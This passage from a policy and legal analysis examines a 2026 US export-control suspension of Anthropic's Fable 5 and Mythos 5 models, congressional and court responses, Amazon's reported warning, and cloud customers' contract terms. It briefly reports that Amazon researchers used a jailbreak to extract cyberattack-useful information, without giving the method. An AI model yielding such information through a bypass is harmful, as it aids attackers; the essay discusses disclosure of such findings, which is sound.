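These opinions matter most if the engineer goes home and sends the same prompt from Toronto. The deemed-export rule no longer applies, and the question becomes whether Anthropic has sent the model to Canada by sending an answer there. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that in such cases access to a capability crosses the border but the technology does not.

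Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for published software. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible because anyone with a subscription could use Fable 5. It seems weaker than the others, since Anthropic never published the model in a form people could copy. But it would be awkward for the government, because if using a model amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the general public before the letter arrived, which looks a lot like publication. The exception would not help with Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use.

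### The government's best arguments

The government's strongest argument concerns the model's answers rather than the model itself. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The control lists include some software for cyberattacks, so Rozenshtein thought an answer that helped someone build or use that software could arguably count as controlled technology. Anthropic certainly releases an answer when it sends one. If the engineer in Boston had asked for a working attack tool and received it, the government would have had a reasonable case.

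But most answers are nothing like that, and the letter restricted the two models rather than a category of answers. It also did not identify the controlled items that the models' answers might help someone build. Answers that Fable had not yet generated were at most potential technology, and BIS itself had said that potential access is not a release. Rozenshtein concluded that Commerce could defend a blanket ban only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters would let too many dangerous answers through. The legal question then depends on how serious Amazon's finding was, a technical matter that is disputed.

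The argument is also harder to make because the 2018 act bars the Secretary from using the provision Lutnick cited to control material protected by section 1702(b), a part of US sanctions law that shields "informational materials" such as publications. The Harvard Law Review essay says that Fable and its answers arguably qualify, but that the export regulations lack this protection. The act does apply the protection to controls on emerging technology, so the objection is stronger than the essay suggests. No court has decided whether an AI model's answers are informational materials.

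Another argument is that enough access amounts to a copy, because a competitor can train its own model on a huge number of answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic had itself warned that Chinese companies were doing this to Claude, which makes it harder for the company to dismiss the risk. But the engineer in Boston who asks Fable one question has not copied it. A control aimed at distillation would target bulk use or suspicious accounts, and would not need to stop an Anthropic employee from using the model at work. The comparison with object code applies here too, since BIS does not treat a laborious way of extracting technology as a release of it.

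Some export lawyers found the government's position persuasive as a matter of caution. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argued that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. This approach is sensible if the government has the power to stop the release, but the paper does not show that it does, because it assumes that answering a prompt is an export.

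The Treasury Department can already restrict some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia. Commerce might have argued by analogy with those sanctions, but they rest on a different statute, which gives the President power over transactions as well as exports.

If Commerce does have the power to control access, it still needs a test for when to use it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguished two tests. Officials could ask whether a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or only whether it has a dangerous capability, regardless of what else is available. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with cheaper models matters a great deal under the first test but hardly at all under the second.

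The second test is more defensible than its critics tend to admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. It is also much easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so the test would allow export-control letters for most of them. Lutnick did not say which test he had used.

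### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give BIS power over remote access (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). Wise explained that BIS did not regard providing cloud computing as an export. The bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rented advanced chips in foreign data centres because they could not buy them.

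The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the 2018 act as a separate activity, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a country. The bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary finds that this use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. That would include both the engineer in Boston and the one in Toronto if Fable counts as a controlled item. The Secretary would also have to keep the relevant committees informed of planned regulations, but would not have to seek their approval.

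The bill weakens Commerce's position, because members of Congress would hardly need to create a power over remote access if BIS already had one. It is good evidence that most people in Washington believed in January that BIS lacked this power. The evidence is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the law.

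The Senate has still not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which was waiting there on 17 November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) listed four other export bills whose wording lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to include three of the four. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would regulate who may rent the chips but would not settle who may query a model. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January.

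Commerce has meanwhile found another way to restrict cloud access. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* describes a rule the department issued in November, which requires a supplier to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Because the rule ties the licence to the chips, which are plainly exportable goods, BIS does not need to argue that remote access is itself an export. The rule also formally removed the Biden-era framework's worldwide licensing system. BIS published the rule and invited comments for 60 days, neither of which it did in Anthropic's case.

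### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions under the heading *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked him to reply by 26 June and offered to hear classified material in private.

The members asked for his legal grounds and whether Commerce had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies, though they cited the wrong subsection for that process. They asked what facts supported the finding about military intelligence, who had tested the models, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. On fairness to Anthropic, they asked when officials had first raised their concern, and whether officials had explained it and given the company a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would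 have to change before the public got the models back, and who would decide.

These were the right questions, and members of Congress shouldn't have had to ask them six days after the order. A company in Anthropic's position needs to know what would end a suspension more than almost anything else, but the export-control letter set no conditions for ending it. The four members wrote as individuals, though, and couldn't compel the department to answer.

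Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export licence applications, but Kessler said BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter.

He was probably right about the military-intelligence regulation, which lets BIS inform a company and doesn't mention other departments. His answer fits the emerging-technology provision less well, because the act requires several departments to identify the technology before Commerce controls it. Officials elsewhere in the government had taken part informally, since White House staff discussed Fable 5 that Friday and said they had consulted the NSA. But an informal discussion leaves no record of who approved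 the decision or what evidence they saw.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Kessler would not confirm or deny them. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said it was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Officials heard of Amazon's finding only a day or so before the letter, so any evaluation of it must have been quick. The government has not published one.

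Members of both parties were unhappy with this way of making policy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly acted through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, and pointed to the President's June executive order as the framework for now. He added that he did not equate more regulation with more national security.

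### The Legion LegalTech suit

The only known court challenge to the letter came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not win back ground lost to competitors while the models were off. The company asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

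Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also made the argument about informational materials. Anthropic did not join the suit and, when asked about it, referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was then negotiating for the return of its models and probably expected a quicker result from talks than from a judge, much as OpenAI had in Italy in 2023.

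Export law would have made the case difficult. Federal agencies normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice of new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the export-control law from the main parts of that act, including the notice requirements and the usual right to judicial review. Congress had long taken this approach. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, described licensing decisions under the earlier export statute as "final and unreviewable".

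The emerging-technology provision separately requires public comment, and the exemption does not remove that requirement. But a company that thinks Commerce skipped this step cannot use the ordinary procedure to challenge the omission in court.

A court can still hear a claim that the government violated the Constitution, or that an agency acted wholly outside the powers Congress gave it, though judges rarely accept the second kind of claim. It therefore mattered a great deal whether access is an export. If it is not, Legion could have argued that Lutnick had no power to act, but if it is, the court would have had little room to ask whether he had used his power sensibly.

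A company that breaks export rules has better access to review than one that obeys them. The National Academies noted that under the earlier statute it was far easier to get a court to review a penalty than an administrative decision, because a company facing a penalty was entitled to notice and a hearing. Anthropic could presumably have kept serving foreign users and contested the penalty afterwards, but no responsible company would have tried this when criminal penalties were also possible.

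In Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label and the accompanying bans, the government had to submit the record behind its decisions. The judge could then assess the evidence, and called the record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Nobody obtained a comparable record for the export letter.

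Legion dropped its suit after the models became available again. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). She was speaking for her client, but the problem she described is real. Legion sued eleven days into an eighteen-day suspension, and courts seldom decide a new question of law in a week. The government can therefore end a short suspension before a court rules on whether it was lawful.

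As a result, no court has decided whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export, whether a model is controlled technology, or whether a rule about military intelligence can justify a ban on all foreigners. Commerce has not given up its position on any of these points. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, from Fox Business, reports that when Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the two models, "including deemed export". He attributed the change to a new evaluation of the risk, not to any doubt about his authority. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

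## Amazon as investor, cloud host and source of the warning

Kessler was answering a question about Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, when he told Congress that the export-control letter "wasn't based on a phone call". By the end of June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic. It also rented computing power to Anthropic and sold Claude to its cloud customers, while developing rival models and investing in OpenAI. Most of these interests gave Jassy a reason to keep Fable 5 on sale, so it is hard to believe that he spoke to officials simply to hurt a competitor. The stronger complaint is that he raised the flaw privately with people who had power over Anthropic, and outsiders still cannot check what he told them.

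### What Amazon had at stake

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. In its quarterly report of April 2026, Amazon (2026) reported buying $8 billion of these notes. It had also just bought $5 billion of non-voting shares and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more as it delivered new computing capacity to Anthropic. Amazon bought the April shares at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had made offers at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon then put another $5 billion into Anthropic's next funding round, announced in May, which left $15 billion of the $20 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which quotes the figures from Amazon's filings.

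Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at about $74 billion at the end of March. The Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) reported that the figure had reached about $190 billion by the end of June, largely because investors in the May round had paid a much higher price. At that value, a 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's worth would have reduced Amazon's holding by $1.9 billion on paper. For the quarter that included the shutdown, Amazon (2026) announced $53.4 billion in non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic. The gain mainly reflected a share price agreed before the shutdown, so it doesn't show that the shutdown was harmless to Amazon.

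Anthropic was also one of Amazon's largest cloud customers. In April it committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, and Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus later put the commitment at $110 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owed this sum "regardless of actual usage". If the commitment already worked that way in June, a short suspension would not have reduced what Anthropic owed Amazon.

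Amazon earned far less from selling Claude to others. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that about 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or $2.16 billion, went through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Reuters calculated that the two platforms together kept about $351 million of this in fees. A 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon alone more than five times that amount. The comparison understates Claude's value to AWS, because sales grew very fast in 2026 and customers who come for Claude may also buy other cloud services.

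Amazon's other AI investments gave it some protection if Anthropic did badly. It had its own Nova models. Early in 2026 it invested $15 billion in OpenAI and agreed to invest $35 billion more if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares. OpenAI committed to spend another $100 billion on AWS, and the two companies agreed to offer services there using OpenAI's models. A customer who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore switch to Anthropic's strongest competitor and still pay Amazon.

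| Amazon's position | How it might influence an executive who learns of a flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Investor in Anthropic | Keep the flaw quiet, or get it fixed before it lowers the company's value |
| Supplier of computing power to Anthropic | Avoid lasting damage to a customer with a ten-year contract; a short suspension matters little |
| Seller of Claude through Bedrock | Keep the model on sale, but avoid blame for hosting something dangerous |
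| Developer of Nova | Let a rival lose its best model |
| Investor in OpenAI and seller of its models | Worry less about losing Claude, because some customers would switch within AWS |
| Supplier to governments | Tell officials early and stay on good terms with them |
| Operator of networks that hackers attack | Get the flaw fixed quickly, whoever has to be told |

By June, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth far more than the $15 billion it had put into OpenAI. If Jassy had cared only about Amazon's investments, he would have called only Amodei. He may have been sincerely concerned about security, wanted to help the administration, or both. He may also have expected officials to press for a fix, since few people could have predicted that export controls would lead to a worldwide shutdown.

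### Shares without votes

Some press accounts gave Jassy a formal role at Anthropic. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) called him a member of Anthropic's board. If that were true, telling the Treasury Secretary about a weakness in the company's main product could have breached his duties as a director to be loyal to the company and keep its secrets.

The claim is probably wrong. In its April report, Amazon described its investment as notes and non-voting shares, alongside a commercial contract, and did not mention a board seat. US antitrust law also generally bars an executive of one company from sitting on a competitor's board. Amazon competes with Anthropic, which acknowledged in its prospectus that its cloud partners are also investors, customers, distributors and competitors (Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*).

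Amazon did not publish the size of its stake in Anthropic before the June shutdown. Just over a week earlier, Fortune (2026) cited estimates in the mid-to-high teens per cent. An amended prospectus in November put the stake at 14.7 per cent after Anthropic's stock-market listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would have owned 23.8 per cent if it had converted all its notes, but that it chose to keep a cap on its ownership.

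According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners such as Amazon mostly hold non-voting shares. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the directors. Amazon therefore could not have used shareholder votes to force Fable 5's withdrawal from the market.

Amazon's influence came from its contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic trained and ran its models partly on Amazon's chips, and could draw on the remaining $15 billion only as Amazon delivered the accompanying capacity. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that relying on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". That dependence also gives Anthropic a good reason to avoid a public quarrel with Amazon, so outsiders can infer very little from its silence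 about Jassy's call.

### The reports of Jassy's call

The technology news site The Information first reported the story on Saturday 13 June. A source then told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week. The Wall Street Journal made the most specific claim, that Jassy had told Bessent how Amazon's researchers used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) relayed that claim the same night in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

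Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that it had spoken to officials, but said that governments often ask for its advice. This general remark suggests, but does not confirm, that the government approached Amazon in June, which fits what a person familiar with the discussions told Politico.

The different accounts of how the contact began may be compatible. An official could well have asked what Amazon thought of the new models during the prearranged call that Fortune's sources described, and each side could later remember the other raising the subject. It matters who raised it because a company that volunteers information about a security risk has chosen to involve the government, whereas it would be awkward for a company to refuse to answer a direct question about one.

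It is also unclear whether Anthropic heard before the government did. Fortune's sources said Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but Amazon has not published the date it sent Anthropic its report. Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday and the earliest reported conversation with officials took place that Thursday, so Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the government knew.

Kessler's denial leaves open how much Jassy's reported call mattered, because the call could have prompted an evaluation of the risk without being the basis for the order. The letter followed within about a day, so the call probably affected the timing.

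Officials might have acted within weeks even if Jassy had said nothing, given the NSA's reported push for export controls and the calls from other companies, but it is harder to judge whether they would have issued the order.

### The case for warning the government

A cloud company is well placed to notice a dangerous model. AWS has security staff who defend a very large network, and it had taken part in Project Glasswing, so its staff knew what a model of this class could do. It runs Fable 5 on its own machines and sells it to companies and public agencies. If its researchers had found a serious weakness and Jassy had kept quiet to protect a $190 billion investment, he would have deserved far more criticism than he got for speaking up.

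Anthropic was also poorly placed to judge its own case. It had just launched its most important product and had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing less than two weeks before, so it had a strong incentive to call a jailbreak minor. Officials needed information from people who understood the technology but did not work for Anthropic, and there were few of them.

These are good reasons to tell the government, but they don't explain why the warning had to go to Treasury Secretary Bessent by phone. He had met Amodei in April and was involved in the administration's dealings with Anthropic, which probably made him a natural choice. But he was much better able to put pressure on Anthropic than to assess whether the finding justified it. CAISI had technical staff who could have tried the bypass themselves.

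Amazon does not seem to have treated its finding as an emergency that justified pulling the product at once. AWS continued to offer Fable 5 on Bedrock after Jassy's call, until Anthropic asked it to stop. If Amazon had believed it was serving customers a cyberweapon, it would presumably have wanted to stop sooner. However, its contract may not have let it withdraw the model alone, and withdrawing it from Bedrock would have left Anthropic's own app running.

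### How researchers report software flaws

Security researchers have a long-established practice, called coordinated disclosure, for reporting flaws in someone else's product. The finder tells the maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and only then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

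If a maker does not reply, or one flaw affects many products, the finder can go to a government coordinating body such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency contacts the makers and helps them agree on a publication date. It does not usually take the product off the market.

Anthropic can respond to a jailbreak by changing a classifier on its own machines, which protects every user at once, while fixing an ordinary software flaw can mean waiting for millions of people to install an update. That makes it more sensible to go to the maker first with a jailbreak. But anyone with a subscription can use a jailbreak immediately, and the people whose software it might expose cannot protect themselves by updating Fable 5, so 90 days is far too long to wait if the danger is serious.

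By the customs of software security, Amazon had a weak case for taking the problem beyond Anthropic after two days. Nobody has shown publicly that attackers were using the bypass Amazon found, and two days was hardly long enough to conclude that Anthropic was ignoring the report. Amazon's case would be stronger if Anthropic had already told it that it would not fix the problem. Sacks alleged a refusal, which Anthropic's side disputed, but the alleged refusal came only in the later talks with the government.

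The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement also gave the industry a private channel for such findings. The main press accounts of Jassy's call do not mention whether Amazon used it.

### What a private call leaves out

Jassy described his concern in a phone call, so outsiders have only anonymous accounts that they can't check and that disagree about the day, the subject and who asked whom. A short written report with the prompts, the model's answers and the date would have shown whether he was describing a defect in Fable 5 or, as Fortune's sources said, a worry about all frontier models. It would also have helped Jassy if the government went further than he intended.

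Anthropic also had no fair chance to answer. If Amazon had sent the same document to Anthropic and the government, Amodei and Bessent could at least have argued about the same prompts that Friday.

The lack of a common standard is harder to fix. Amazon's safety framework did not cover Claude, and nobody can tell whether Jassy would have called Bessent about a similar bypass in one of OpenAI's models or in Nova. The government seems to have had no general rule either. The Information, citing a US official, reported that the administration was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other AI companies, though Reuters could not verify the report.

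None of this requires Jassy to have acted in bad faith. A person with financial interests on several sides of a question can give honest advice, but the listener should know about those interests and hear from the other party. Officials surely knew that Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and they may have found the warning more credible because it went against Amazon's own interest. That inference is reasonable, but the investment does not show whether Amazon's researchers had judged the bypass correctly.

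### Means of holding Jassy to account

The most obvious check on Amazon is its contract with Anthropic, which the companies have not published in full. Confidentiality clauses usually protect information that one party entrusts to the other. Amazon could argue that the finding belonged to it because its researchers discovered the bypass by testing a product on general sale. That argument would be weaker if the researchers had relied on technical details that Anthropic gave AWS as its cloud host. Only Anthropic could sue Amazon for breach of confidentiality, and Anthropic needs Amazon's chips.

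If Amazon's shareholders complained that Jassy put a very large investment at risk, he could reasonably reply that concealing a known danger from government customers could have cost Amazon more than a fall in Anthropic's value. American courts also rarely second-guess an executive's business judgement without evidence of bad faith, a personal conflict of interest or gross carelessness. Amazon held no votes in Anthropic, so it did not owe the other shareholders the duties of a controlling owner.

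Securities law produced some disclosure about the consequences of the call, but not about the call itself. Anthropic disclosed the June restrictions in its prospectus and warned that the government might take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Amazon had to report the value of its stake in Anthropic, so investors can find that out fairly precisely. But neither company had an obvious duty to publish a conversation between a chief executive and a cabinet member, so investors cannot find out what Jassy told Bessent about Anthropic.

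Competition law offers less help than it appears to. Investors have often kept deals like Amazon's outside formal merger review by taking non-voting shares, as Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) explains. Under the long-standing Noerr-Pennington doctrine, US antitrust law also generally does not punish a company for asking the government to act against a competitor, even if the company hopes to benefit. The main exception is for sham requests, where the company abuses the official process itself and does not really want the outcome it asks for, but there is no sign of that here.

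Congressional oversight is the only one of these checks known to have been used, and Congress used it lightly. Jayapal's questions at the July hearing and the four House members' letter in June went to the government, not to Amazon. Amazon did not respond when S&P Global asked for comment on the hearing. A committee could have asked Jassy to testify or demanded Amazon's report to Anthropic, which would have quickly answered several of the open questions.

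### Amazon after the shutdown

The two companies went on doing business as before. When Amazon (2026) announced its third-quarter results in October, it listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the new models on Bedrock, along with several from OpenAI. Later in the year, OpenAI announced that its models had grown faster in their first six months on Bedrock than any other provider's. Amazon would have earned money from that growth with or without the June shutdown, so the growth is poor evidence of a motive.

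Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, came closest to addressing the subject in an interview with Observer around AWS's annual conference, which ended on 4 December. Asked what Amazon got out of partnerships such as Project Glasswing and the Frontier Model Forum, he said they were less about business than about the effect on society. He added that it was very important for the industry and for Western allies "to not overly constrain model production".

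Schmidt's remark is in tension with the result of Amazon's warning, which was that those same allies lost access to a leading American model for 18 days. However, Schmidt was not talking about Fable 5, and one can warn officials about a flaw while opposing broad limits on AI. Jassy does not appear to have given a public account of the call.

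## What cloud customers were told and what they were owed

Companies that used Fable 5 through a cloud platform had no real warning before it stopped working in June, and their contracts hardly entitled them to any. Anthropic's terms also rule out compensation for a suspension required by law. Customers with another model ready could keep working, while those whose products ran only on Fable 5 had to adapt them over a weekend.

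### Friday night on the three platforms

AWS told Bedrock customers on Friday night that access had stopped because of the export-control order, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). It said Opus 4.8 and all other models were unaffected and referred customers to Anthropic's statement for details. In that statement, Anthropic apologised for the disruption but could not say when the models would return.

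Customers' software received a much less informative message. APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), a notice from a company that resells access to AI models, reproduces the error its Bedrock requests were returning about an hour after the AWS notice. It was a generic internal server error that advised trying again, and APIYI's software had already tried three times. Programs usually retry after such an error because the fault is usually temporary. Here retrying was useless, and an engineer who saw only the error would probably have looked for a bug.

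Platforms can easily give customers a clearer message. LLM Gateway, which passes requests on to several companies' models, once suspended Fable 5 over what it called a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. Its *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes how the company returned an error message with the model's name and an explanation that it was no longer available. The company's routing system also skipped the model automatically.

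Google Cloud's public change log, the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), records the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June but not its withdrawal or return. Google may have told customers about these changes by email or on another page.

Microsoft's services lost the model in the same way, according to The State of AI, an industry news site. Foundry customers were using an early version of the service. Microsoft did not make Claude generally available on Foundry until 29 June, while Fable 5 was still off, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). On 12 June, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026), which offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding tool, added a note to its launch announcement. GitHub told users that it had suspended the model that day, listed the Claude models that remained and apologised.

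The State of AI also reports that sessions already under way failed and that new requests went to a weaker model. The switch can't have happened everywhere, since APIYI's Bedrock requests failed. Interruptions mattered more for Fable 5 than for most models, because AWS had advertised it for tasks lasting several days. A customer who had started such a task on Wednesday could have lost whatever the software had not saved.

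Companies further down the chain had to tell their own customers. Netlify did so early on Saturday morning. It marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, according to Pingoru, although Fable 5 stayed off until July.

The remaining Claude models were not entirely reliable either. Anthropic logged errors on Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute, at 10:03 pm on the Friday, according to IsDown. Opus 4.8 had errors for another 42 minutes on 17 June (Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026)), and several models had errors on 23 June (The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026)). Customers moving over from Fable 5 may have added to the load, but Anthropic had logged similar errors on several models in the week before the suspension.

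### A patchy return

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". The model returned to Amazon Bedrock with little delay. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's products, reports a response from the model at 2:50 am Eastern time that day.

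That answer came through a setting that keeps requests within the United States. Classmethod's requests through the global setting failed, some with the same generic error that APIYI had seen during the suspension. Requests through Mantle, Bedrock's newer entry point, returned a message that the model did not exist. The two sample programs in AWS's launch post used these two paths, so a customer who copied them might have concluded that the suspension was still in force. This was one company's test, and the company's account settings may have caused some of the failures.

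GitHub also re-enabled the model in Copilot on 1 July. Google Cloud and Foundry customers regained access soon afterwards, but the date isn't in Google's release notes.

Anthropic let most subscribers to its own apps use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they had to pay extra. It announced no credit for customers of the cloud platforms.

### Planned retirement and emergency stops

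Customers get far more warning when a company retires a model on schedule. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's earliest retirement date is the same on Bedrock as on Anthropic's own service, and AWS will mark it as a legacy model for at least six months before retiring it. On 8 July Google Cloud gave six weeks' notice that it would shut down the Grok 4.1 models, and on 21 July it gave three months' notice for a group of open models. GitHub announced its September removals a month ahead and suggested a replacement for each model.

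In their general contracts, the three cloud companies have long promised about 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important feature. Each contract makes an exception where security or the law requires faster action, and the June withdrawal clearly fell within it.

### What the contracts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend all or part of a customer's service at once on several grounds:

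- there is a risk to the service, or an attack on it
- the customer or its users have broken the rules
- the law prohibits Anthropic from providing the service, or providing it would become materially more expensive
- one of Anthropic's own suppliers has cut it off

Anthropic must then make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, with no minimum period, and restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the cause is gone. It doesn't promise to give reasons and accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. For other claims, its liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and the cost of a substitute. For services in preview, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. The preview limit may have applied to Foundry customers in June.

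A customer that buys Claude through a cloud platform deals with at least two companies. Anthropic's terms disclaim responsibility for the platforms, and customers pay the platform. Google Cloud nevertheless applies Anthropic's commercial terms to Claude on its service, so a Google Cloud customer can lose access on either company's grounds.

| | Anthropic directly | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud, Google-managed | Microsoft Foundry |
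| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds for an immediate stop | Risk or attack, broken rules, legal ban, higher costs, a supplier's cut-off | AWS's own, including broken terms or unanswered questions about use | Google's own, including risk, broken terms or legal requirement, plus Anthropic's | Mainly Anthropic's, since it runs the service |
| Notice | Reasonable efforts, in writing | On notice, with no waiting period | On notice, with no waiting period | As with Anthropic |
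| Customer's chance to respond | Talks for 45 days, then arbitration | AWS may email questions first | Google may ask for an explanation first | As with Anthropic |
| Who would owe a service credit | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic |

The table takes Google's grounds for suspension from *Service Suspension and Termination*, a record by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The record also lists six months without any use of the service as a reason for suspension.

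The three cloud companies' standard contracts, and OpenAI's standard business contracts, have also usually capped damages at about a year's fees. Choosing one of these companies over another therefore gives a customer little extra legal protection, although a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* requires Google to give customers 30 days' notice before moving a generally available feature into the category whose prompts it stores and reviews. The addendum contains no similar promise about withdrawing a model.

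#### Challenging a closed account

Anthropic's commercial terms do not include an appeal process for customers whose accounts it closes by mistake. ConductAtlas found no appeal process, notice period or refund mechanism in the company's usage policy either. Anthropic may still reconsider a closure when a customer complains, but the contract does not require it to.

A customer must first try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was suspended. It can then go to arbitration in San Francisco, or in Dublin if it is based in Europe. The terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order, but these can be hard to get, as Parler found when it failed to win one against AWS in 2021.

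Appealing a closed account would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not restore access until the government reversed its decision.

### Losing the only model on a Friday evening

Suppose a company sells software that summarises insurance claims. It handles 1,000 claims a day, including weekends, and charges $6 for each. On Wednesday 10 June it moved all this work to Fable 5 on Bedrock.

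The cost of each claim is based on an example in tokenmixai's *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, an article by a developer at a service that routes requests between models. In the example, the model reads 100,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, and writes 20,000. At the prices of the time, that cost $2 on Fable 5 and $1 on Opus 4.8. The company therefore made $4 on each claim before its other costs, and by Friday evening it had spent about $6,000 on Fable 5.

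#### What it can claim

A cloud customer can claim practically nothing from Anthropic, because the law barred Anthropic from continuing and the terms exclude liability for such a suspension. The customer also can't recover lost profits or the cost of changing models.

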